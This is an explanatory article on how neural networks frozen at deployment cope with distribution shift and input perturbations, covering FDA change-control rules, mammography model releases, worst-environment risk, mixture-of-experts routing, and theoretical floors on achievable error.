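# Robustness and accuracy under distribution shift in neural networks that are frozen at deployment

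## Frozen models, distribution shift and three kinds of error

A neural network is a function whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. In many products, the weights then stay fixed until the next release, and a network in this state is called a frozen model. The data it receives in use seldom match the training examples, because hospitals buy new scanners, seasons change and populations move. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Separately, small disturbances to a single input, such as sensor noise or a deliberate change to a few pixels, can alter the network's output even though the correct answer is the same.

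A frozen model has to handle ordinary data, shifted data and disturbed data with one set of weights. *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts* (Guo, Spitzel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "impossible triangle" of frozen deployment. The paper studies graph neural networks, which process linked items such as papers that cite each other, but models for images or text face the same problem. Its theorem covers only one simple family of models, so it doesn't show that handling all three is impossible in general.

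### Why networks stay fixed between releases

Freezing a model ensures that users run the version the developer tested. Makers of medical devices also have a legal reason to freeze their models. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, described in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the agency authorised the change in advance as part of a written plan. The guidance, which FDA reissued in August 2025, also allows for software that modifies its own model automatically, so US rules do not forbid continuous learning. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that a model that keeps learning could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed.

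Advance plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one. A model with a plan can stay frozen between updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes Fibresolve, a lung-disease test that had both a locked model and a plan. Its update still had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on separate test patients.

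Change therefore tends to come in steps, which can be large enough to matter to individual patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two releases of the commercial mammography program Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The older release gave its highest risk score to 642 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 689. This was a clear improvement overall, but the newer release gave a lower score to 11 cancers that the older one had scored highest.

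*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that clearly shows what happens between releases. Version 1.2 of Google's mammography system ran at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24, without influencing anyone's care. The system gives each case a score and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score passes a threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds on older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

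The weights had not changed, and the system still ranked cases well. Its AUC, the probability that a random case with cancer scores higher than a random case without it, was 0.98 per breast in both the old and new data, though the new figure is less certain because it rests on only 73 cancers. Kelly and colleagues changed only the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They suspect several causes, including newer scanners, a different mix of cases and human readers who had begun recalling fewer women. The older data give the scanner explanation some independent support, since the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

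### What can change in the data

Write $x$ for an input, such as a mammogram, and $y$ for its label, such as "cancer". A data distribution assigns a probability to every pair of the two, and one can split that probability in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The usual types of shift differ in which factor moves.

- Covariate shift changes the inputs, $p(x)$, and leaves the label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, alone. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
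- Label shift changes how common each label is, $p(y)$, while the inputs that go with each label, $p(x \mid y)$, look the same as before. In an outbreak more people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms.
- Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$, the label given the input. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

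These types overlap more than the list suggests. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses the outbreak example to show this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people with a disease cough, as do 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, a coughing patient has about an 8% chance of having it. If 20% of patients have it, the chance is about 69%. The disease causes the same symptoms in both cases, but the correct prediction for a coughing patient changes. This happens only when the input leaves some doubt about the label. If a scan settles the diagnosis, a change in prevalence does not change the prediction.

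Authors also disagree on definitions. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) requires the relationship between input and label to change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the relationship change. The looser definition is more useful for a frozen model, because a changed relationship causes the same problem whether or not the inputs also change. Real cases usually combine more than one kind of shift. In London, the scanner changed the images, and the share of women with cancer changed too.

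*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) states that adapting to a shift is impossible if the joint distribution can change arbitrarily. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the shift, and they do this by specifying a set of environments. An environment is one data distribution that the model may encounter, such as the data from one hospital, one camera or one year.

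### Three ways to measure error

Guo and colleagues define three risks, one for each demand on a frozen model. Let $f$ be the model, $D_0$ the training distribution, $D_e$ the distribution in environment $e$, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as a prediction gets worse. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $\sup$ means the largest value. The first quantity is the average loss on data like the training data:

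$$R_{\text{fit}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the model's error rate on ordinary test data, and its clean accuracy is one minus that rate.

Worst-environment risk takes the same average separately in each test environment and keeps the highest:

$$R_{\text{env}} = \sup_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

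A model with error rates of 4%, 6% and 20% in three hospitals has a worst-environment risk of 20%. A model with error rates of 9%, 10% and 11% has the same average, 10%, but a worst-environment risk of 11%. The worst-environment risk depends on which hospitals the evaluator chooses to include.

Ordinary training lowers $R_{\text{fit}}$ but gives no protection when the environment differs, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. One common remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst average loss over every distribution within some distance of the training data. If the developer chooses a short distance, the real environment may lie outside it. A long distance covers more cases but makes the model conservative, since it must guard against shifts that may never occur. Li and colleagues prefer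 to judge a method by its loss in the environment where the model is deployed, which can be much lower than the worst case. That is a fair measure of how a deployment went, but nobody can compute it beforehand without knowing the environment.

Stability risk concerns disturbances of single inputs. Let $B(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ that count as allowed small perturbations, and let $d$ measure the distance between two outputs:

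$$R_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_0}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(x)} d\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Stability risk does not depend on the label $y$, so a model that gives the same output for every input has a stability risk of zero even though it is useless. Studies of deliberate attacks therefore often report adversarial loss instead. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the largest value of $\ell(f(x+z),y)$ over all disturbances $z$ up to a given size. A wrong prediction that stays the same under every disturbance adds nothing to stability risk but a good deal to adversarial loss, so results in one measure do not carry over directly to the other.

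### The Lipschitz constant

Checking every allowed perturbation of every input is rarely feasible. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the function, gives a cruder guarantee. For the linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w \cdot \delta$, which is at most $\lVert w\rVert$ times the length of $\delta$, so the Lipschitz constant is $\lVert w\rVert$, the length of the weight vector. With $w = (3, 4)$ it is 5, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5.

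If a model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no allowed perturbation is longer than $\rho$, its stability risk cannot exceed $L\rho$, so a small $L$ guarantees stability. A model with a large $L$ may still be stable on the inputs that occur in practice, because the function may be steep only far from them.

The scale of the output also matters. Dividing $w$ by ten reduces the Lipschitz constant tenfold but leaves the sign of $w \cdot x$ unchanged for every input, so a classifier that uses only the sign makes the same decisions, and they are just as easy to flip. A limit on the constant affects robustness only when the outputs must reach a certain size, for instance because the loss penalizes low-confidence scores. Guo and colleagues keep the constant low in their network's final layer by adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training.

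### Two properties of a feature

A feature is any property of the input that a network can use for its prediction. A feature is perturbation-sensitive if small changes to the input can alter it a great deal. It is shift-sensitive if it predicts the label in training but its link to the label changes between environments. Many papers call shift-sensitive features spurious. A core feature is one whose link to the label holds in every environment under consideration. The examples below are illustrations, not measurements, and concern a network that names the animal in a photograph.

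| | Small input changes alter it a great deal | Small input changes barely alter it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its link to the label holds everywhere** | Fine fur texture that separates two similar species | The animal's overall shape |
| **Its link to the label changes between environments** | A faint noise pattern from the one camera that photographed most of the cows | A green meadow behind the cow |

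All four combinations can occur, so neither property implies the other. Requiring stability discourages reliance on the features in the left-hand column, including fur texture, even though it is good evidence. A change of environment reduces accuracy when a model relies on features in the bottom row, including the meadow, which no small disturbance would remove.

A linear model can be stable under small disturbances and still fail under distribution shift. Suppose the texture signal is +0.1 for one species and −0.1 for the other, the background signal is +10 and −10, and both match the species in every training picture. To output +1 or −1, the model needs a weight of 10 if it uses the texture but only 0.1 if it uses the background. A disturbance of 0.1 can therefore reduce the texture model's output to zero, while it shifts the background model's output by only 0.01. But in a region where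 the two species have swapped habitats, the background model gets every picture wrong, despite its Lipschitz constant of 0.1.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to deliberately perturbed inputs. For each training example, the program searches within a fixed radius of the input for the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small steps in the direction of rising loss and pulling the result back if it leaves the radius. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input, keeping the original label, and repeats the search as the weights change.

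### Following an input through a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts is a network, or a layer of one, that contains several sub-networks called experts and a small component called the router. For example, when a photograph reaches a layer with three experts, the router uses it to compute a score for each expert, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If all three experts ran, their outputs might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5.

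Under hard routing only the expert with the highest weight runs, and the layer's output is 0.9. Soft routing runs all three and averages them, $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.72$. In symbols, with $p_i(x)$ for the router's weights and $f_i(x)$ for the experts, soft routing computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Hard routing is popular because a developer can add experts, and so parameters, while the computation per input stays roughly the same. But it also makes the network's function discontinuous, as Puigcerver and colleagues note. Near a tie between two experts, a tiny change in the photograph can switch it from one to the other. With soft routing, the weights on the experts change gradually.

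In a large network, the layer's output feeds into further layers, some of which may have their own routers. The router is trained together with the experts, and developers usually add a loss term that spreads inputs among the experts, because routers otherwise tend to send nearly all inputs to a few experts.

### Frozen weights and fixed computation

When the developer freezes a mixture of experts, the router's weights stop changing along with the rest of the network's, but two inputs can still take different paths through the network. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish a static rule, which applies the same computation to every input, from input-conditional routing, which chooses or weights computation paths by the input. They write a routed model as $f(x) = F(r(x), x)$, where $r(x)$ is the routing decision and $F$ carries it out. A static rule is the special case in which $r$ is the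 same for every input. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, because ordinary networks also contain units that output zero for some inputs and not for others. A mixture of experts mainly makes this selection larger and assigns it to a separate component.

A frozen model with routing is still a single function, so unless it is deliberately random, it gives the same output for the same input in every hospital and every year. A router can send night and day photographs to different experts because the photographs differ. But if two hospitals produce the same scan and the correct prediction differs between them, the router sends both scans to the same experts. The model will then be wrong in at least one hospital unless it receives information about the hospital or someone updates it after release.

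## A worst-case limit that applies to every fixed function

A frozen model gives the same answer to identical inputs in every environment. When the correct answer to an input differs between environments, the model's worst-environment risk therefore has a lower limit, called the conflict floor.

### The conflict floor

Suppose that an input has label 1 with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B. A model that always answers 1 is wrong with probability 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B, so its worst error is 0.8. Always answering 0 gives errors of 0.9 and 0.2, so the worst error is 0.9. If the model answers 1 at random with probability $q$, its errors are

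$$\text{err}_A = 0.9 - 0.8q, \qquad \text{err}_B = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

Raising $q$ lowers the error in A and raises it in B, so the worst-case error is smallest where the two errors are equal. At that point, $q = 0.5$ and both errors are 0.5. A predictor that also received the environment as an input would answer 1 in A and 0 in B, with errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Label noise therefore accounts for 0.2 of the minimum worst-case error, and the conflict between the environments accounts for the other 0.3.

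No model that receives only the input can have an error below 0.5 in both A and B. In a mixture of three parts A and four parts B, the label is 1 with probability $(3 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.2)/7 = 0.5$, so any function of the input is wrong half the time. Its error on the mixture is a weighted average of its errors in A and B, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. This applies to a linear model, a deep network and a mixture of experts, whose router receives the same input. More training data or more parameters would not change the result.

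The limit also applies to a predictor that outputs a score instead of flipping a coin. Under squared error, the best single score is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 in both environments, whereas a predictor given the environment would have errors of 0.09 and 0.16. A gap also remains when risk is averaged over environments. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes this average risk as the simplest goal in the field, which authors often assume without saying so. If A and B are equally likely, the best fixed answer has an average error of 0.45, against 0.15 for a predictor given the environment.

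Usually only some inputs are in conflict. Suppose that each environment has an exact rule for the label, $f_A$ or $f_B$, and that $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$. Wherever the rules disagree, any answer is wrong in one of the two environments, so

$$R_A + R_B \;\ge\; \sum_{x:\, f_A(x)\neq f_B(x)} \min\{p_A(x),\, p_B(x)\}$$

If hospitals A and B see the same mix of scans but label 10% of them differently, a fixed function's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 10%, so the higher rate is at least 5%. If each of the scans they label differently is five times rarer at B, this lower bound on the higher rate falls to 1%.

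The joint error $\lambda$ is a closely related quantity from the theory of domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled training data and unlabelled test data. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) uses $\lambda$ for the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in a given class can reach. For every classifier in the class, the larger of the two errors is at least $\lambda/2$. In the example with A and B, $\lambda$ is 0.9, which gives a limit of 0.45, slightly below the true floor of 0.5. But $\lambda$ also includes error from label noise and the limitations of the class, so a large value doesn't prove that the environments conflict. Estimating $\lambda$ is generally impossible without test labels, so a developer can't measure it before deployment.

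### When the conflict disappears

The sum above is zero if no conflicting input occurs in both environments. This happens when the input reveals the environment, for example when each hospital prints its name in the corner of its scans. A network could then learn a different rule for each name, but it would have no rule for a hospital that was absent from training. The argument also does not apply to a predictor that receives more than a single input, such as a batch of scans or other context from the hospital.

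There is also no conflict if the environments share one rule for the label, but in some problems they don't. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) simulates a model that predicts 30-day hospital readmission. In the simulation, each hospital's policies directly affect readmission, so two patients with identical records can have different risks at different hospitals.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, assume a single unknown rule, so conflict cannot arise. They note that minimising the worst error over all possible inputs is still impossible in general unless the learner has seen every input with its label. They therefore consider only test distributions that spread widely over the possible inputs. For these, they prove that evenly spread training data are the best choice if the learner reaches the same average error on any training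 distribution.

The resulting guarantee is fairly weak. For a classifier with 1% error on evenly spread data, the simplified bound allows an error as high as 30% on test distributions at least as diverse as an even spread over half the possible inputs. A shared rule removes the conflict, but the training data may not be enough to identify that rule.

### The identification floor

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how much this missing information costs in a linear model. In environment $e$, the inputs $X_e$ and the target $Y_e$ follow

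$$X_e = A_e + u, \qquad Y_e = \beta \cdot X_e + v$$

Here $A_e$ is the shift that the environment adds to the inputs, $u$ is the inputs' ordinary variation and $v$ is everything else that influences the target. The true weights $\beta$ and the joint distribution of $u$ and $v$ are the same in every environment. But $u$ and $v$ may be correlated, because a hidden factor can influence both. For example, frailty might change a patient's laboratory values and slow recovery. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. It causes an ordinary regression to attribute some of the effect of frailty to the laboratory values.

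Now take a predictor with weights $w$. Its error on one example is $(\beta - w)\cdot(A_e + u) + v$. Squaring this, averaging it and choosing the worst allowed shift gives the robust risk:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(w) = (\beta-w)^\top(\Sigma_u + M)(\beta-w) + 2(\beta-w)^\top c + \sigma_v^2$$

The matrix $M$ limits the size of the shift in each direction, $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance of $u$, $c$ is the covariance between $u$ and $v$, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of $v$. The best weights are $\beta + (\Sigma_u + M)^{-1}c$. Without shifts, these are the ordinary regression weights, which depend on the confounding. As the shifts grow, the second term shrinks and the weights approach $\beta$.

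The developer needs $\beta$ to use the formula, but the training data determine it only partly. Comparing a shifted training environment with an unshifted one shows how the target responds to the shift, which gives $\beta$ along the direction of that shift. In a direction that never shifted, an input may predict the target because it affects the target or because a hidden factor affects both. One can change $\beta$ in such a direction and adjust the confounding to compensate, leaving the training distributions unchanged. Kostin and colleagues call two such sets of parameters observationally equivalent, and more data from the same environments would not distinguish them.

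They therefore look for the lowest risk that any predictor can guarantee over all the equivalent possibilities. This requires a limit on the size of the true weights, since otherwise the worst case can be infinite. Let $C$ be the greatest possible length of the unknown part of $\beta$, $\gamma$ the strength of shifts in seen directions and $\gamma'$ their strength in unseen ones. The worst-case risk is

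$$\gamma'\big(C + \lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert\big)^2 + \gamma(\beta_S - w)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta_S - w) + R_0(w)$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the part of $w$ that lies in the unseen shift directions, $\beta_S$ is the known part of $\beta$, $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes the seen shifts and $R_0$ is the error on unshifted data. The best achievable value is at least $\gamma' C^2$ plus the lowest robust risk for the seen shifts alone. The term $\gamma' C^2$ is the part of the identification floor that no algorithm can remove.

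### Why unseen directions cost more

An example with a single input shows the difference. Suppose the input and the target both have mean 0 and variance 1 in unshifted data, and their covariance is 0.5. Ordinary regression gives the input a weight of 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 when the input is ignored.

The table below applies the formulas of Kostin and colleagues to invented numbers. In the "seen" columns, the training environments are enough to determine that the true weight is 0 and that a hidden factor causes the whole correlation. In the "unseen" columns, the input never shifted in training, and the true weight could be anything between −1 and 1. Shift strength is the average squared shift.

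| Shift strength | Seen: best possible error | Seen: ordinary regression | Unseen: best guarantee | Unseen: ordinary regression, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.975 | 3 | 10 | 21 |

In the seen direction, the best possible error levels off at 1. The model can move its weight towards the true one, so that a shift changes the prediction and the target by the same amount. The only remaining error is then the variance of $v$. In the unseen direction, the model can't close the gap between its weight and the true one, and that gap causes more error as the shift gets stronger.

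Part of the added error in the seen direction comes from conflict between environments. If every input in an environment shifts by the same amount, a predictor given that amount could subtract it and keep its error at 0.75. A fixed function can't do this because it can't distinguish a shifted input from an unusual unshifted one.

The same formula explains why the optimal predictor stops using an unseen direction once shifts are strong enough. If the true weight could be −1 and the model uses a weight of 0.5, the gap can reach 1.5, whereas with a weight of 0 it is never more than 1. Using the input reduces the error on unshifted data, so some weight is worthwhile while the shifts are small. The best weight is 0.36 at a shift strength of 0.1 and 0 at strengths of 0.5 or more.

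The best weight approaches zero under very large shifts because positive and negative weights are assumed to be equally possible. If the developer knew that the true weight lay between 0 and 2, the best weight would instead approach 1, the middle of that range. The floor also depends on $C$, which the developer has to choose rather than estimate. The theory is therefore more informative about how the risk grows with the shift than about the exact size of the risk in a real application.

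### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues first ran a simulation with 15 inputs and six shifted training environments, which left nine directions unseen. When the test shifts stayed within the seen directions, ordinary regression's error rose steadily as the shifts grew stronger, while the robust methods' error levelled off. With shifts in two of the unseen directions, every method's error rose, but it rose much more slowly for the predictor that minimises the worst-case risk above.

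The researchers then used measurements of gene activity in single cells, from a dataset of experiments that each suppressed one gene. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes that correlated with it most strongly. Each training set had 10,691 unaltered cells and 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had reduced activity. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments on the other two input genes, so the shift was in a direction absent from the training data. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift, and averaged each result over 84 cases (28 target genes with three training sets each).

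When the test data contained no unseen shifts, anchor regression and a related method called DRIG had the lowest errors. Both methods protect against stronger versions of the shifts in the training data. Once the test data included unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary regression. The worst-case predictor did better than both, and its lead grew with the share of unseen shifts. Kostin and colleagues show the errors only as curves, so the experiment supports this ranking but not a precise estimate of the gain. The experiment also used linear models with three inputs, and neural networks may behave differently.

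### What an invariant predictor gives up

An invariant predictor relies only on relationships that hold in every environment. In the linear model, it uses the true weights $\beta$. In the one-input example, the true weight is 0, so the predictor's squared error is 1 at every shift strength. Ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.75 without shifts, which rises to 1 at a shift strength of 1. The invariant predictor is therefore better only when the shift strength exceeds 1, and its squared error on unshifted data is one third higher than that of ordinary regression.

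In general, invariance raises the error on ordinary data by $c^\top\Sigma_u^{-1}c$. This increase is zero if there is no hidden confounding, because the true weights are then also the most accurate ones on ordinary data. Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training can outperform invariant methods when the shifts are limited in strength, or when they act directly on the target or on the hidden factors.

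Even a perfectly invariant predictor can do worse in a new environment. *GRIT* (2025) divides the test risk into the training risk, the effect of a change in how often the stable features take each value, and the effect of a change in the unstable features. Ignoring the unstable features removes only the last effect. For example, an animal classifier that uses only body shape is unaffected by a new background, but its error rate still rises if the new region has more animals with ambiguous shapes.

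A developer can also choose a compromise between ordinary accuracy and protection against shifts. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) takes the directions in which two training environments differ and minimises the worst risk over shifts along them. One parameter sets the strength of these shifts, and increasing it gives more protection but less ordinary accuracy. Because the directions come from the training data, the method gives no guarantee against shifts in other directions.

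Binkyte and colleagues argue more ambitiously that knowledge of causes can resolve the conflict between robustness and accuracy. A model can raise its accuracy on the training distribution by using any predictive correlation, including those that fail elsewhere. A causal graph, which records how variables influence others, identifies the relationships that should hold when the environment changes. The developer can then discard only the unstable correlations, and judge the model by its accuracy after such changes instead of on the training distribution.

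This is a good reason to prefer the invariant predictor when large shifts are likely, but it is still less accurate on unshifted data. In the one-input example, the causal predictor has an error of 1 on that data, compared with 0.75 for regression, and changing the measure of success only makes that loss count for less. Knowing the graph also can't remove the conflict floor. If a hospital's policy really affects readmission, a model whose inputs don't identify the hospital can't adjust for the policy.

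Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also has demanding conditions. An incorrect graph can make the model ignore the wrong variables. Methods that work without a graph need varied training environments, and if those environments all share the same confounding, the methods may learn a spurious correlation that is stable in training. In their readmission simulation, a model that used only partial causal knowledge and trained on several hospitals did better at an unseen hospital than the model with the full graph. The simulation uses a single artificial set of equations, and they present it as an illustration of the argument.

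### The cost of distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't need a causal graph, since it guards against every distribution within a radius $r$ of the training data. Suppose that in the one-input example the shifted distribution can move inputs by a root-mean-square distance of up to $r$ while the targets stay the same. The most harmful choice moves each input in whichever direction increases its own error, and the worst squared error for a weight $w$ is

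$$\Big(\sqrt{w^2 - w + 1} + r\,|w|\Big)^2$$

With $r = 0.25$, the best weight falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the error on unshifted data rises from 0.75 to 0.80. With $r = 0.5$, the best weight is 0 and the error is 1, the same as for the invariant predictor. If the method guarded only against a random shift of the same size in a seen direction, the best weight would be 0.4 and the unshifted error 0.76. The method raises the unshifted error more than this because it also protects against shifts that fit each example's error exactly, which may be very unlikely in practice.

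Li and colleagues prove a general bound with the same trade-off. For ordinary training, the bound on the extra loss in the deployment environment includes a shift term, which is a Lipschitz constant times the distance between that environment and the training distribution. With distributionally robust optimisation, the shift term includes only the distance beyond the radius, but the bound gains a penalty that grows with the radius. If the constant is 2 and the distance is 5, the shift term is 10 for ordinary training, 4 with a radius of 3 and 0 with a radius of 5.

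These are upper bounds, so they do not show that a model will gain or lose that much. But for ordinary training, Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss grows in proportion to the shift. They also find that the method works best when the developer knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions a guarantee needs when a learner has labelled training data and unlabelled test data. The assumptions it examines include that the two sets of inputs have similar distributions and that a single classifier has low error on both. Stavropoulos cites the paper for the conclusion that some constraint on how training and test labels relate is necessary. Without one, two rules could agree on every daytime photograph and disagree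 on every night-time one, and unlabelled night photographs would not show which rule is right.

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) attributes to Ben-David and colleagues a bound on test error that separates the two sources of difficulty. The bound has four terms: the best training error, a term for the finite sample, the average disagreement between the training and test label rules, and the distance between the training and test input distributions. The disagreement term corresponds to conflict. The distance term covers inputs that the training data represent poorly, where the learner may not be able to identify the rule.

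One popular remedy is to train a network whose internal features have the same distribution in both environments. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the features match and the training error is low, but adaptation still fails. This could happen if a network placed the healthy patients of one hospital where it placed the sick patients of the other, and vice versa. The two sets of features would then match perfectly, but the classifier would be wrong about everyone in the second hospital.

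Even when strong assumptions make adaptation possible, it can require a very large number of examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the environments are closely related and that a simple rule labels the test data without error. The number of examples required still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled test examples, which are often easy to collect, but a model frozen before anyone collects data from the new environment can't use them.

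Domain generalisation is harder in this respect because the learner has labelled data from several environments but no data from the test environment. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) assumes that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same population, and proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how many training environments the learner needs. The number depends on how freely the models in the class can succeed in some environments while failing in others. If one known model is best in every environment, the learner needs no training environments.

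*Rural Readiness* (2026) drops the assumption of random sampling and lets an adversary choose the environments. Its lower limits on the amount of data needed hold even if a classifier that fits all the training environments also fits the test environment perfectly. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) cites a computational limit from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who treat domain generalisation as a repeated game and show that generalising beyond mixtures of the training environments is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

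## How a stability limit caps the use of informative features

Conflict between environments and gaps in the training data raise a frozen model's worst-case error even when its inputs are unperturbed. Requiring the model to be stable can raise this error further, because a stable model can make only limited use of features that are sensitive to perturbation, even informative ones, and so loses part of the accuracy they offer. The stability floor is the worst-case error that remains because of this limit.

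Mathematicians can prove that such a floor exists in simple models. Researchers dispute whether it explains why real networks lose accuracy, because limited data, small networks and poor training methods can cause the same drop.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each input also has $k$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $my$ and variance 1, where $m$ is small.

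With $p = 0.95$, $k = 10{,}000$ and $m = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. A classifier built for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

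Suppose an adversary may change every feature by up to $\rho = 2m = 0.06$, which is small compared with the ordinary variation of each weak feature. By moving all the weak features against the label, the adversary changes their mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the adversary can change each feature by $2m$ or more, then

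$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% means $\delta = 0.01$, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures, so the bound cannot be improved at that point.

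### Why more data would not help

The proof compares attacked inputs with ordinary ones. When an input's label and strong feature are both +1, the attack gives its weak features exactly the distribution they have under label −1. An ordinary input has the same mixture of features when its label is −1 but its strong feature is wrong. A classifier that correctly answers +1 for the attacked input therefore misclassifies the ordinary one.

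The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. The combination of a strong feature indicating +1 and weak features typical of −1 is therefore 19 times as common among attacked inputs with label +1 as among ordinary inputs with label −1. As a result, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Because the calculation uses the true distributions rather than a sample, Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the trade-off would persist with unlimited data.

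This is the same argument that produces the conflict floor, with clean data and attacked data as the two environments. If a developer judges a classifier by the larger of its clean error and its error under attack, the lowest possible error is 5%, compared with about 0.1% without the attack.

However, the weak features have the same link to the label in every environment, so they are not spurious, and a search for invariant features would give no reason to discard them. In the animal example, they correspond to the fur texture.

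Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training objective determines which features a linear classifier uses. When the weak features are made slightly stronger, minimising the ordinary loss gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial loss gives a clean and robust accuracy of $p$. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used ordinary training for linear classifiers restricted to features that correlate fairly well with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding features that correlate less with the label raised their clean accuracy and lowered their robustness, as the theory predicts.

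### The cap for a frozen graph network

The theorem of Guo and colleagues expresses a similar conflict as a limit on one number. Their model first splits the features $X$ of a graph's nodes into a smooth part $X_L$, which varies little between linked nodes, and a non-smooth part $X_H$, which contains the rest. For instance, if a node has the value 5 and the average over its neighbourhood is 3, a simple averaging filter gives a smooth part of 3 and a non-smooth part of 2. The prediction is

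$$f(G,X) = h(X_L + \eta X_H), \qquad \eta \ge 0$$

where $G$ is the graph, $h$ is the component that turns the combined features into a prediction, and $\eta$ is the reliance weight. With $\eta = 1$ the model uses the original features, and with $\eta = 0$ it uses only the smooth part. Training sets $\eta$, and the frozen model then applies the same value to every input.

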